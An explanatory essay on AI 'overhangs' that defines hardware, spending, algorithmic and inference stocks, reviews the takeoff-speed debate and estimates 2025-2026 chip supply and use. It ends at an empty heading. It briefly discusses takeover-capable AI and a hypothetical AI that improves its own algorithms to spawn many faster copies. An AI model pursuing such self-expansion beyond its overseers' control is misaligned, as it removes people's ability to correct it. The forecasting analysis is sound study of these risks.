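# Hardware, algorithmic and inference overhangs in AI: how to measure them and judge the arguments built on them

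## What an overhang is and where the idea came from

In AI, an overhang is a stock of unused capacity that could quickly make AI systems much more capable or much more numerous if someone released it. The capacity may be computer chips that are busy with other work, money that companies have not spent on AI, better methods that nobody has yet found or adopted, or the ability to run many copies of a finished system. People use the word mostly to argue about warning time. If AI improves only as fast as its inputs grow, governments and companies can expect to see very powerful systems coming. If a large stock of capacity is unused because one piece is missing, supplying that piece could bring several years' worth of change at once.

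### Compute, training, inference and takeoff

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, or the hardware that supplies it. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps; FLOP/s is the rate per second. A language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT uses compute in two phases. During training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. During inference, the finished model answers a question or carries out a task, reading and writing text in short pieces called tokens. The developer pays a large training cost once per model, then a small inference cost each time someone uses it.

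Suppose a company uses all 10,000 of its chips for 100 days to train a model that can run on 8. Once training ends, those 10,000 chips can run 1,250 copies of the model at once, with no further training cost. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) guessed that these were roughly the chip numbers for OpenAI's GPT-4.

Researchers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. In the podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (AXRP, 2024), Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, put this gain for language models at roughly threefold a year, meaning that after twelve months developers needed about a third as much compute to reach the same performance. As an example, he cited the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who was then retraining GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with newer designs at a much lower cost. At that pace, the imagined company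 could repeat its 100-day run a year later in about 33 days, or train for the full 100 days as though it owned 30,000 chips. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff gives people time to train experts, try different approaches and negotiate treaties, but in a fast one they have only the preparations they made beforehand. An overhang is one of the main reasons people give for expecting a fast takeoff.

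### Spare computers waiting for software

The idea of an overhang predates the term. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008), an early theorist of AI risk, observed that hardware had advanced far beyond AI theory, so nobody knew how to use the world's very fast computers for thinking. Getting the theory right could then cause a sudden jump in AI capability. Yudkowsky gave more weight to the possibility of an AI rewriting its own algorithms, and treated the underused hardware as a further reason to expect a jump.

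Two years later Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, took up an argument that several AI researchers had made: within decades, chips as powerful as a human brain will be cheap, and software for human-level AI will follow within about twenty years. Their conference talk dealt with the possibility that the software takes much longer. In Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), chips go on improving past the point of human equivalence while researchers remain stuck on the ideas. When the last idea falls into place, the available hardware far exceeds what a single human-level AI requires. Sandberg called the surplus a "hardware overhang", and its owners could use it to run many copies at once, or faster or bigger versions. (The two also concluded that AI which arrives early should develop more smoothly.)

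Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used the phrase "computing overhang" in their 2012 chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, has an encyclopedia entry called *Computing Overhang* that cites the chapter but uses the phrase in a somewhat different sense. In the entry, an overhang exists when new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. The entry's 2012 text gave two reasons to expect this. Programs of the time, such as chess engines and IBM's quiz-playing Watson, used large computers mainly to search deeper or wider, which is probably not the best use of the machines. The human brain also evolved without any plan, so its algorithms are unlikely to be the most efficient ones for producing intelligence. This claim is harder to check than Shulman and Sandberg's, because the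 number of existing chips can be estimated from sales figures, while the size of LessWrong's overhang depends on algorithms that nobody has written.

Bostrom's book brought the term to a wide audience and gave it a place in a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom's formula for the speed of progress divides optimization power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. He offered it as a qualitative guide, without units. Overhangs lower recalcitrance. If many easy gains are available when a system reaches human level, the same effort produces faster progress. Bostrom listed three kinds of overhang. A hardware overhang means that enough computing power may already exist to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. A content overhang is ready-made material,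 such as the internet, that the system can absorb once it reads well enough. Bostrom pictured a machine working through the Library of Congress within a few weeks. An algorithm overhang, which he thought possible but perhaps less likely, consists of improvements that people have designed in advance.

A project that has used little hardware can scale up by a larger factor than one that already uses a lot. Bostrom's example was a program that runs on a personal computer. Its owners could scale it up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, whereas scaling up a program that already fills a supercomputer by the same factor would cost far more.

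An early objection came up in an online reading group's session on the chapter, *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*. One participant asked why an AI that could read at enormous speed would reach human level without already having read most of the internet. The same objection applied to hardware, since a developer would surely already be using plenty of chips if they were cheap and useful. Another participant replied that the ability to use these resources might itself arrive in one step, but conceded that this step would then need its own explanation. The objection has turned out to be right about content, because developers trained their models on much of the public web years before those models could match a skilled person at most kinds of work. The large body of unread text in Bostrom's example therefore no longer exists in that form.

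AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a short reference page from 2018, has become the standard statement of the original meaning. It describes a situation in which, by the time anyone develops the software for powerful AI, enough hardware to run many such systems already exists and its owners can divert it from other uses. The page contrasts this with a situation in which the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI is costly to build and remains rare. Modern machine learning has blurred the contrast, because the chips used to train a model can run it afterwards. The company with 10,000 chips had none to spare during training, as in the second situation, but the day after training ended it could run 1,250 copies of the model on them.

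### From copies to training runs

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, changed what many people meant by an overhang. It was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and could do far more, yet its training cost was trivial compared with the research budgets of the largest technology companies. Some observers inferred that the world might already be in a new kind of overhang, in which developers had for some time been able to build transformative AI (systems that would remake the economy) but had not because nobody realised it was possible. If so, once somebody did realise, the result would be far more capable than anyone expected.

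In this version, executives hold the capacity back because they lack conviction, not because a theory is missing. When they change their minds, they first release money. This version also concerns the period *before* the decisive system exists, when the constraint is how large a training run someone is willing to attempt.

In *Taboo “compute overhang”*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) reported asking friends what "hardware overhang" meant and getting different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this concept useless, with good reason. Given perfect methods, a developer could presumably train a human-level system on very little hardware, so the statement may well be true, but we can't infer from it what anyone can build this year. A claim that there is enough hardware is meaningful only if it specifies a level of algorithms.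 Stein-Perlman suggested instead that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, but advised dropping the term or defining it on every use.

That candidate is close to what most people now mean, largely because of the debate over whether to pause AI development. Suppose a law caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP while chips keep getting cheaper and companies keep buying them. If the law lapses when a leading developer could manage a run of 10^28 FLOP, the overhang is a factor of 100. Later in 2023, in *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman defined the term similarly, as the extent to which leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to. In this sense of the term, a policy creates the stock and a political event releases it.

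The size of an overhang depends on which inputs keep growing during a pause. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a reply to people who oppose a pause because of overhang risk, lists several bottlenecks besides chips. It argues that a sharp spike after the pause would be much less surprising if only one input, such as hardware production, had been held back while everything else continued at the same speed.

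The older meaning is still in use. Replying on the AI Impacts site to the reader who had compared GPT-4's training and running costs, Stein-Perlman acknowledged that people had used "overhang" to mean that inference is cheap, but thought this usage had become less common. A year later, in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) deliberately returned to the AI Impacts definition as the one closest to the original. devrandom estimates that the hardware that trains a language model of human-level ability could run millions of copies of it at once. The right figure could be in the thousands or the millions, depending on the size of the training cluster and how many tasks one set of chips can handle in parallel.

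Some current uses are looser still. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) applies the word to everything that was in place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022: chip factories that could switch to AI processors, digital text to train on, and office work that people already did on computers. These conditions help explain the rapid growth since then, with installed AI computing capacity doubling about every seven months by the essay's figures. Although chip factories can switch to new designs easily, the industry has not tapped all this potential at once, and by the essay's account it may take a few more years to run out. When the industry uses up an overhang over four years or more, the result is a steep trend that forecasters can see and extend, rather than a sudden jump.

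### Before and after the breakthrough

The changing definitions cover two kinds of claim. One is about how many copies of a very capable system could run, and how fast, once someone has trained it. The other is about how much larger the next training run could be than the last on the way to such a system. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's first post proposed distinguishing "post-AGI" from "pre-AGI" overhangs, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The commenter defined the post-AGI overhang more narrowly, as the gap in intelligence between the first AGI and a better design that AI-assisted research could soon produce with the same compute.

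Either kind can exist without the other. If the company with 10,000 chips has borrowed all it can and bought every chip on offer, it cannot enlarge its next training run, but it can still run its 1,250 copies. A developer whose system needs every machine it owns to run a single copy cannot run any more copies, but it has a great deal of room to train something larger if a backer is willing to multiply its budget by a hundred.

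The effects also differ. A larger training run may produce a more intelligent model, while extra copies produce more work of the same quality, perhaps sooner. This is why Bostrom considered it straightforward to turn hardware into collective intelligence or speed, but less straightforward to turn it into better thinking. People may use "overhang" when they fear a sudden jump in what the best system can do or a sudden, large increase in the number of competent digital workers, but these two concerns need quite different evidence.

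### Four stocks

Most of these claims involve one or more of four stocks. The last column of the table gives an example of each for the imagined company, using invented numbers.

| Stock | What lies unused | What could release it | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing chips, beyond those that a powerful system needs | The software for such a system arrives | A million similar chips elsewhere could run 125,000 copies |
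| Spending | Money that developers could quickly move into AI | Executives or governments see a reason to spend | The company can pay for 100,000 chips instead of 10,000 |
| Algorithms | Much better methods within researchers' reach | Someone finds a method, or others adopt it | 10,000 chips do the work of 100,000 |
| Inference | The ability to run many copies of a trained model | Training ends | 1,250 copies on the first day |

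Bostrom's content overhang is missing from the table because developers have already used up most of it.

Gains from algorithms multiply gains from chips, so ten times as many chips and algorithms ten times as efficient give a hundred times the effective compute. But spending and chip supply limit each other. If a company can pay for ten times as many chips but can find only three times as many, its training run grows threefold. Multiplying a budget increase by a separate allowance for spare chips therefore counts the same growth twice.

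A "deployment overhang" is the gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) attributes this gap to the speed at which models are improving. Slower model development would shrink it, whereas opponents of a pause fear that a halt would enlarge a different overhang, the stock of unused training capacity.

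## How to state an overhang claim so that it can be checked

"There is a large compute overhang" could refer to any of the four stocks, and nobody can test the statement until its author answers six questions.

1. Which stock is it: chips, money, methods, or the ability to run copies of a trained model?
2. Who holds it? A developer can redirect its own chips fairly quickly, but chips that belong to a thousand firms come with a thousand sets of contracts.
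3. What is the comparison? A stock may be large next to the biggest training run so far, or next to what one powerful system needs in order to run.
4. What event would release it?
5. How long would the release take?
6. How much more could AI systems do afterwards?

Suppose someone says that the imagined company with 10,000 chips has a hundredfold overhang. To let others check this, they could specify that a cloud provider owns a million similar chips and would hand over all of them within six months if a successful demonstration persuaded the company's backers to pay. They could add that a model trained on those chips for 100 days could do a month of programming work unaided, which the current model cannot. Any part of this may turn out to be false. For instance, the provider may have leased half its chips to someone else, or the larger model may fail at the programming.

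### The overhang factor and the release time

The answers to the third and fifth questions supply two numbers. The first is the overhang factor, H:

H = capacity available ÷ capacity in use or needed

For a claim about the next training run, the divisor is the capacity that developers use now. For a claim about copies, it is the capacity that one copy needs. In the example, H is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or 100. The second number is the release time, t, which is half a year. Together they give the speed of release in orders of magnitude per year:

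speed of release = log10(H) ÷ t

The term log10(H) counts the factors of ten in H, so it equals 2 for a hundredfold stock, and the speed is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 orders of magnitude per year. If capacity ordinarily grows threefold a year, ordinary growth is log10(3), or about 0.48 orders of magnitude per year. The release therefore adds about 4.2 years of ordinary growth (2 ÷ 0.48) in half a year. Spread over four years, the same stock adds 0.5 orders of magnitude per year, which a forecaster who had extended the old trend would barely notice.

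The table shows how many times faster than ordinary growth a release would be, again assuming threefold growth a year.

| Overhang factor | Ordinary growth it equals | Released in 6 months | Released in 1 year | Released in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 4.2 times | 2.1 times | 0.5 times |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 8.4 times | 4.2 times | 1.0 times |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 12.6 times | 6.3 times | 1.6 times |

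These figures assume that the stock supplies all the growth during the release. If the company drew on the stock while its ordinary supply also kept growing threefold a year, the two speeds would add, so a hundredfold stock released over four years would roughly double the usual pace. People would notice the change but could still follow it.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the standard definition of hardware overhang, measures jumps in other technologies in a similar way. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now stands at 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the new value arrived 95 years early. By this method, the hundredfold release arrives 3.7 years early. AI Impacts records only jumps of ten years or more. At threefold annual growth, a ten-year jump would require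 a release of about 100,000-fold within six months. The group examined 38 trends, mostly chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps, and found ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than a century. A 3.7-year jump is small by comparison, but a government that needs three years to draft and pass a law could still act too late.

H measures capacity, so the sixth question, about capability, needs separate evidence. On the AI Impacts blog, Stein-Perlman asked how much weaker a training run of 10^28 FLOP would be today than a run of the same size a few years from now. Stein-Perlman's answer was somewhere between two extremes, one in which capability depends on compute alone and a developer with enough money can buy it, and one in which compute far beyond that of any past run adds almost nothing. This was partly because developers learn from practice and would do a 10^28 FLOP run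 better if they had done one of 10^27 a year earlier.

### Why a stock alone does not make a jump

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that easy copying can amplify a jump in progress but can hardly cause one. When a company releases a better audio player, for example, millions of people can install it at once, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Similarly, if nearly equal AI systems were already running on the same chips last month, copies of the new system add little.

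In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that this system will already change the world almost as much. He expected world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

He also applied the argument to training budgets, in a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later discussed online. If a developer can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum for an AI that would only transform it, because that developer would have had six months of enormous profits. Taken literally, budgets that double every six months grow by 0.6 orders of magnitude per year, only a little faster than ordinary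 growth, and use up a hundredfold stock in about 3.3 years. Earlier developers have therefore already used most of the stock by the time someone trains the most powerful system.

The argument works best for things people pay for. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second, at a time when the best guns reach 100. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to cross that line, so bullet speed might jump while the value a buyer gets for each dollar hardly changes. Nuclear weapons may be a real case. AI Impacts estimates that they represented about 7,000 years of progress, at the earlier rate, in energy released per unit of weight. It found no clear progress in their cost-effectiveness, though the evidence on cost is weak. Anyone who predicts a jump should therefore specify which measure will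 jump, such as performance or value per dollar.

Christiano's argument also assumes that developers can see the gain and are free to pursue it. A legal cap on training runs stops them from building the intermediate systems, so unused capacity can build up even though everyone knows about it. Investors also cannot gradually use up the benefits of a method that nobody has thought of. The argument is strongest for chips and money in an open market, and weaker for undiscovered algorithms and capacity restricted by law.

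### Threshold effects

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that a smooth change in an input can have a sudden result. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call this a threshold effect and illustrate it with nuclear fission. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons and each produces 0.999 new ones on average, about 45 remain after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, there are about 22 billion. A little more uranium can move the reaction from the first case to the second.

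Their evidence that intelligence behaves like this comes from evolution. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger, yet only humans have travelled to the moon. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky added that an earlier system may contain 95% of the ideas in a later one yet have less than 10% of its effect. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

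Christiano had anticipated the chimpanzee example. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve abilities it had never targeted. AI developers, by contrast, work directly on making their systems useful. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When the company sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because it had neglected an obvious source of profit for years. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still proves that a small change in design can unlock many skills at once. He is right that such changes are possible, but the human case is much weaker evidence about how often they will surprise companies that are searching for them.

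A claim about a threshold can be true without a claim about an overhang, and vice versa. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate of growth has not changed and no stock has been released. Releasing a stock shortens the time it takes to cross a threshold. Suppose a critical set of skills emerges over a tenfold increase in compute. At threefold growth a year, people have 2.1 years to watch the skills appear, but if a hundredfold stock is released over six months, they have three months.

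Crossing one threshold could also release another stock. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power to run. By the usual measure, it leaves almost no spare hardware. But if it can discover better algorithms and chip designs, a thousand much faster AIs might soon follow. In this scenario, H is close to 1 for hardware but very large for algorithms.

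The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that AI is unlikely to gain the ability to do AI research all at once. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work and a professor solves the few problems they cannot, so AI could plausibly do two thirds of the research before it can do all of it. As AI takes over more work, the human time needed for each discovery should fall gradually. This is a good reason to expect some warning, though the last stages could still pass quickly.

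### What would tell the two views apart

Christiano's forecast about world output is a poor test in practice because the result would come late, and because Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep many useful systems, such as self-driving cars, off the market until after far more powerful AI exists. As an earlier test, they chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave a somewhat higher probability than Christiano to an AI winning gold soon. In 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Yudkowsky gets some credit for the forecast, but Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. The medal was therefore weak evidence of a sudden jump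 in ability.

A more direct test would be to train a series of models with the same methods and increasing amounts of compute, then measure their success at a task that matters, such as carrying out a research project. A steady rise in success over two or three orders of magnitude of compute would support Christiano, while a jump from almost never to almost always within a factor of three would support Yudkowsky and Soares. The testers would have to choose the task in advance, because Yudkowsky expects that someone will always find a smooth trend in hindsight. A second test is to compare prices. If customers pay nearly as much for last year's best model as for this year's, a slightly worse system is almost as valuable.

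Smooth results can never rule out a threshold further ahead, and If Anyone Builds It concedes that nobody knows where the thresholds lie. But a long run of smooth results should lower the odds of a nearby threshold. Someone whose argument relies on a threshold should name the ability involved and estimate how much more compute separates failure from success.

### Common errors

Some estimates multiply factors that share a bottleneck. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* estimated that a training run could be about 32,000 times larger after a three-year pause, multiplying 64 for better chips, 64 for better algorithms and 8 for bigger budgets. But better chips and bigger budgets together give 512 times the computing power only if factories can make enough of the new chips. If factories could supply one developer with only 20 times its former computing power, the total, including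 the 64 for algorithms, would fall to 20 × 64, or 1,280.

The ordinary growth rate used for comparison has to cover the same inputs as H. If hardware and algorithms each improve threefold a year, their combined growth is ninefold, and a factor of 1,280 that includes both equals about 3.3 years of progress. Comparing that factor with hardware growth alone would give 6.5 years.

Many claims also leave out the time it takes to redirect hardware. Chips in use elsewhere have owners, customers and contracts, and a large training run needs chips that are closely connected. If the company in the example needed two years to assemble its million chips, the release would be about twice as fast as ordinary growth, rather than more than eight times as fast, as the original claim implied. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that the delay matters especially if the final approach to superhuman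 AI would take only a couple of years anyway. In that case, an overhang takes much time away from safety researchers only if developers can use it up within months, which the author doubts.

Finally, many claims don't state the threshold. AI Impacts' definition of hardware overhang refers to "powerful AI systems" without saying what such a system can do or how many chips it needs. A million chips could run 125,000 copies of a system that needs 8 chips, but only 125 copies of one that needs 8,000. Two people who agree on the number of chips can disagree by a factor of 1,000 about the size of the overhang.

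## Measuring whether spare hardware exists today

Researchers can estimate the number of AI chips in the world to within about a factor of two. They know much less about how those chips are used, and any claim about spare hardware depends mostly on that. A chip in constant use by a paying customer is spare only if someone is willing and able to take it from that customer.

### The world's stock of AI chips

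AI chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimates, converts them into "H100-equivalents". The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. The conversion compares how many 8-bit operations, a simple kind of arithmetic, each chip can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. In theory, an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In practice it performs fewer, partly because chips wait for data from memory and from each other.

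Chip makers rarely publish the number of chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates sales for Nvidia, the largest seller, by dividing its reported revenue by an estimated price for each model. It estimates that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4.3 million chips of the H100's generation and 2.5 million of the next one, Blackwell, excluding sales to China. Nvidia's chief executive gave totals of 4 million and 3 million, so the estimates were off by about 8% and 15%. Estimates for Amazon's chips are based on weaker evidence.

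By the end of 2025, sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). New chips may take one or two quarters to start running in a data center, so between 12 million and 16 million were in operation. The computing power sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. In 2023, by Epoch AI's figures, it grew roughly sixfold. The total stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

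At that pace, sellers will have delivered about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The sales figures give nearly the same total, since sellers delivered about 13 million in 2025 and adding 2.5 times that amount to the existing 20 million makes about 53 million. If installation takes as long as before, 33 million to 42 million of them will be running. These extrapolations could easily be wrong by several million, but they show that more than 60% of the stock will be under a year old, so old chips that companies have stopped using can make up only a small share of it.

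### The largest training run

The largest training run with a published estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5×10^26 FLOP. If it lasted 100 days and the chips ran at a third of their rated speed, it needed about 88,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data center by computing power in Epoch AI's survey, now has 1.1 million. It belongs to SpaceXAI (xAI's name since it became part of SpaceX) and could repeat the Grok 4 run in about eight days.

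Developers have almost certainly completed larger runs since then, but they publish little about them. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has continued, the largest run of late 2026 used around 5×10^27 FLOP. Under the same assumptions, that takes about 880,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or four fifths of Colossus 2, the largest existing site. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown only 3.3-fold a year. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will soon have to last longer or use several sites.

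The world's running AI chips have roughly 40 to 50 times the capacity of this extrapolated run, or 400 to 500 times if the comparison is with Grok 4. Both comparisons treat the chips as though they had one owner. About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and an American developer could not simply rent it.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But ownership is a poor guide to use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta use many of their own chips for work other than developing and running frontier AI models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest developers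 had available in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI used the power needs of the chips Nvidia was selling at the time to estimate how many chips that could run. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a very close figure, 1.64 million. The figures for Google and Meta depend on how the parent companies divide their chips. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning computing capacity goes to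 its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and also runs some of Google's own models for businesses.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of the chips then running. The other chips are also in use. Smaller developers train and run language models on them, and other companies use them to generate video, control robots, study biology or choose which posts and advertisements people see.

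The largest developers are gradually taking over these chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute and keep growing fourfold a year while the world's stock triples. They double their share in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. The developers' compute grows by 0.60 orders of magnitude a year and the world's stock by 0.48, so taking chips from others adds only about 0.12 a year, which a forecaster would see as a slightly steeper trend. Once the two developers use most of the world's chips, their growth slows because they can expand only as fast as factories produce new ones.

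### What the developers' chips do

The best evidence on how a developer divides its compute is for OpenAI in 2025, when Epoch AI found a roughly even split between R&D and serving customers, based on reported figures. In 2024, a larger share had gone to R&D, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training.

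If OpenAI still split its computing power evenly between serving customers and research at the end of 2025, each had about 870,000 H100-equivalents. If the 2024 pattern also held, final training runs used less than half of the research chips, or under a quarter of the whole fleet. These proportions may have shifted since. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and serving the extra customers takes more chips.

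Developers use experiments to choose the methods for a final training run. Someone who counts only final runs may mistake research chips for spare hardware. A company that gave up all its experiments could train a larger model, but its methods would be less well tested, which limits how much it would gain by moving research chips into one big run.

### Idle chips, redirectable chips and ordinary computers

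People who say the world has plenty of spare computing power often add together three very different kinds of hardware: idle AI chips, AI chips busy with other work, and ordinary computers.

Idle AI chips are the smallest stock. The large data centers in Epoch AI's survey typically draw 60% to 80% of the power they were built for, because of idle time and maintenance. Power is only a rough guide to idleness, since busy chips do not always draw their maximum and idle chips still draw some power. Taken at face value, the figure means that 20% to 40% of installed capacity is unused on average, or about 7 million to 17 million H100-equivalents in late 2026. Using all of it would raise output by a factor of only 1.25 to 1.7, and operators cannot use all of it because they have to shut machines down for repairs and keep some free for busy hours.

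Companies also hold chips that they have not yet switched on. At the end of 2025 this stock was 4 million to 8 million H100-equivalents, and by the end of 2026 it may be 10 million to 20 million. These chips will produce the next two quarters of ordinary growth, so adding them to a growth forecast as a separate reserve counts them twice. They may also be waiting for power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) points out that chips sit in warehouses if the grid cannot supply enough electricity for them.

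The stock of chips that a company could redirect within weeks is larger. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, so it keeps the same chips for years and can change their use from week to week. The five developers will control about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 if their stocks have grown only as fast as the world's, or about 24 million if all of them have matched OpenAI's fourfold growth. No single company can direct all of these chips, and OpenAI would control between 4.5 million and 7 million of them.

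Chips outside a developer's control take longer to obtain. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on additional hardware, up to about a quarter the size of OpenAI's fleet, and OpenAI probably cannot switch that hardware to research. Google could reassign the chips behind its own products fairly easily, but it has promised other chips to outside customers. Large transfers happen when both sides want them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone added a quarter to the compute Anthropic had in December 2025.

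Ordinary computers are numerous but of little use for training frontier AI. If a billion phones each performed 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second, as good recent phones can, their combined nominal speed would equal that of about 18 million H100s. But phones and laptops lack the fast memory that large models need, and their network connections are far too slow for ordinary training methods, which require chips to exchange results constantly.

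Chip production figures also indicate that the count of AI chips covers nearly all the hardware suited to frontier AI. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor production by value in 2025, but over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and of the packaging that joins this memory to the processors. Most advanced processors therefore go into other machines, but hardly any of those machines have the memory and packaging that AI chips use.

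### Scarcity and slack in late 2026

If large numbers of good chips were idle, the price of renting them should fall. The H100 is a useful test because it has been on sale since late 2022 and newer chips are much better. A one-year H100 rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. Rents rose in 2026, and Epoch AI reported in May that prices across the industry had gone up by about 30% during the year. By mid-October, an index of transactions at specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53, but came from only 36 listings. These prices cover different kinds of contract, so the comparison with 2024 is rough. Even so, a four-year-old chip would not normally hold its price if many were idle.

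Other signs of scarcity are weaker. Leaders of most major AI companies have said they want more chips than they can get, but a company can want more chips while using the ones it has badly. Companies are also ordering years ahead. Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips, has arranged financing with two investment firms for more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The two developers had about 3.3 gigawatts between them at the end of 2025. An order for 2028 reflects what buyers expect to need then, and is weak evidence about whether chips are idle now.

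The signs of slack in November are mainly brief movements in price and spending. The rental price of Nvidia's B300, one of its newest chips, fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour in the week to 28 November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) also reported that rental prices rose that week for the slightly older B200, the H100 and the H100's successor, the H200. A general surplus should lower all four prices.

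Growth in spending on AI models also slowed, from 40% in October to 8% in November, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). But customers used 79% more tokens in November than in October, and paid 39% less for each on average. Cheaper tokens can come from price cuts, more efficient models or a move to smaller ones, none of which requires idle chips, and chip rents rose that month.

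When a developer gives up a data center, the departure matters less than whether another company rents it and at what price. SpaceXAI gave up Colossus 1, and Anthropic took it at what Epoch AI suspects was a large premium, which suggests that SpaceXAI had spare capacity while Anthropic was short of it. Returned capacity would be evidence of a surplus if it stayed empty or the next tenant paid much less, and if rents for every type of chip also fell for several months. On balance, the market was still short of chips in late November 2026, but published rents cover only part of it because the largest developers use long private contracts.

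### Which hardware overhangs the figures support

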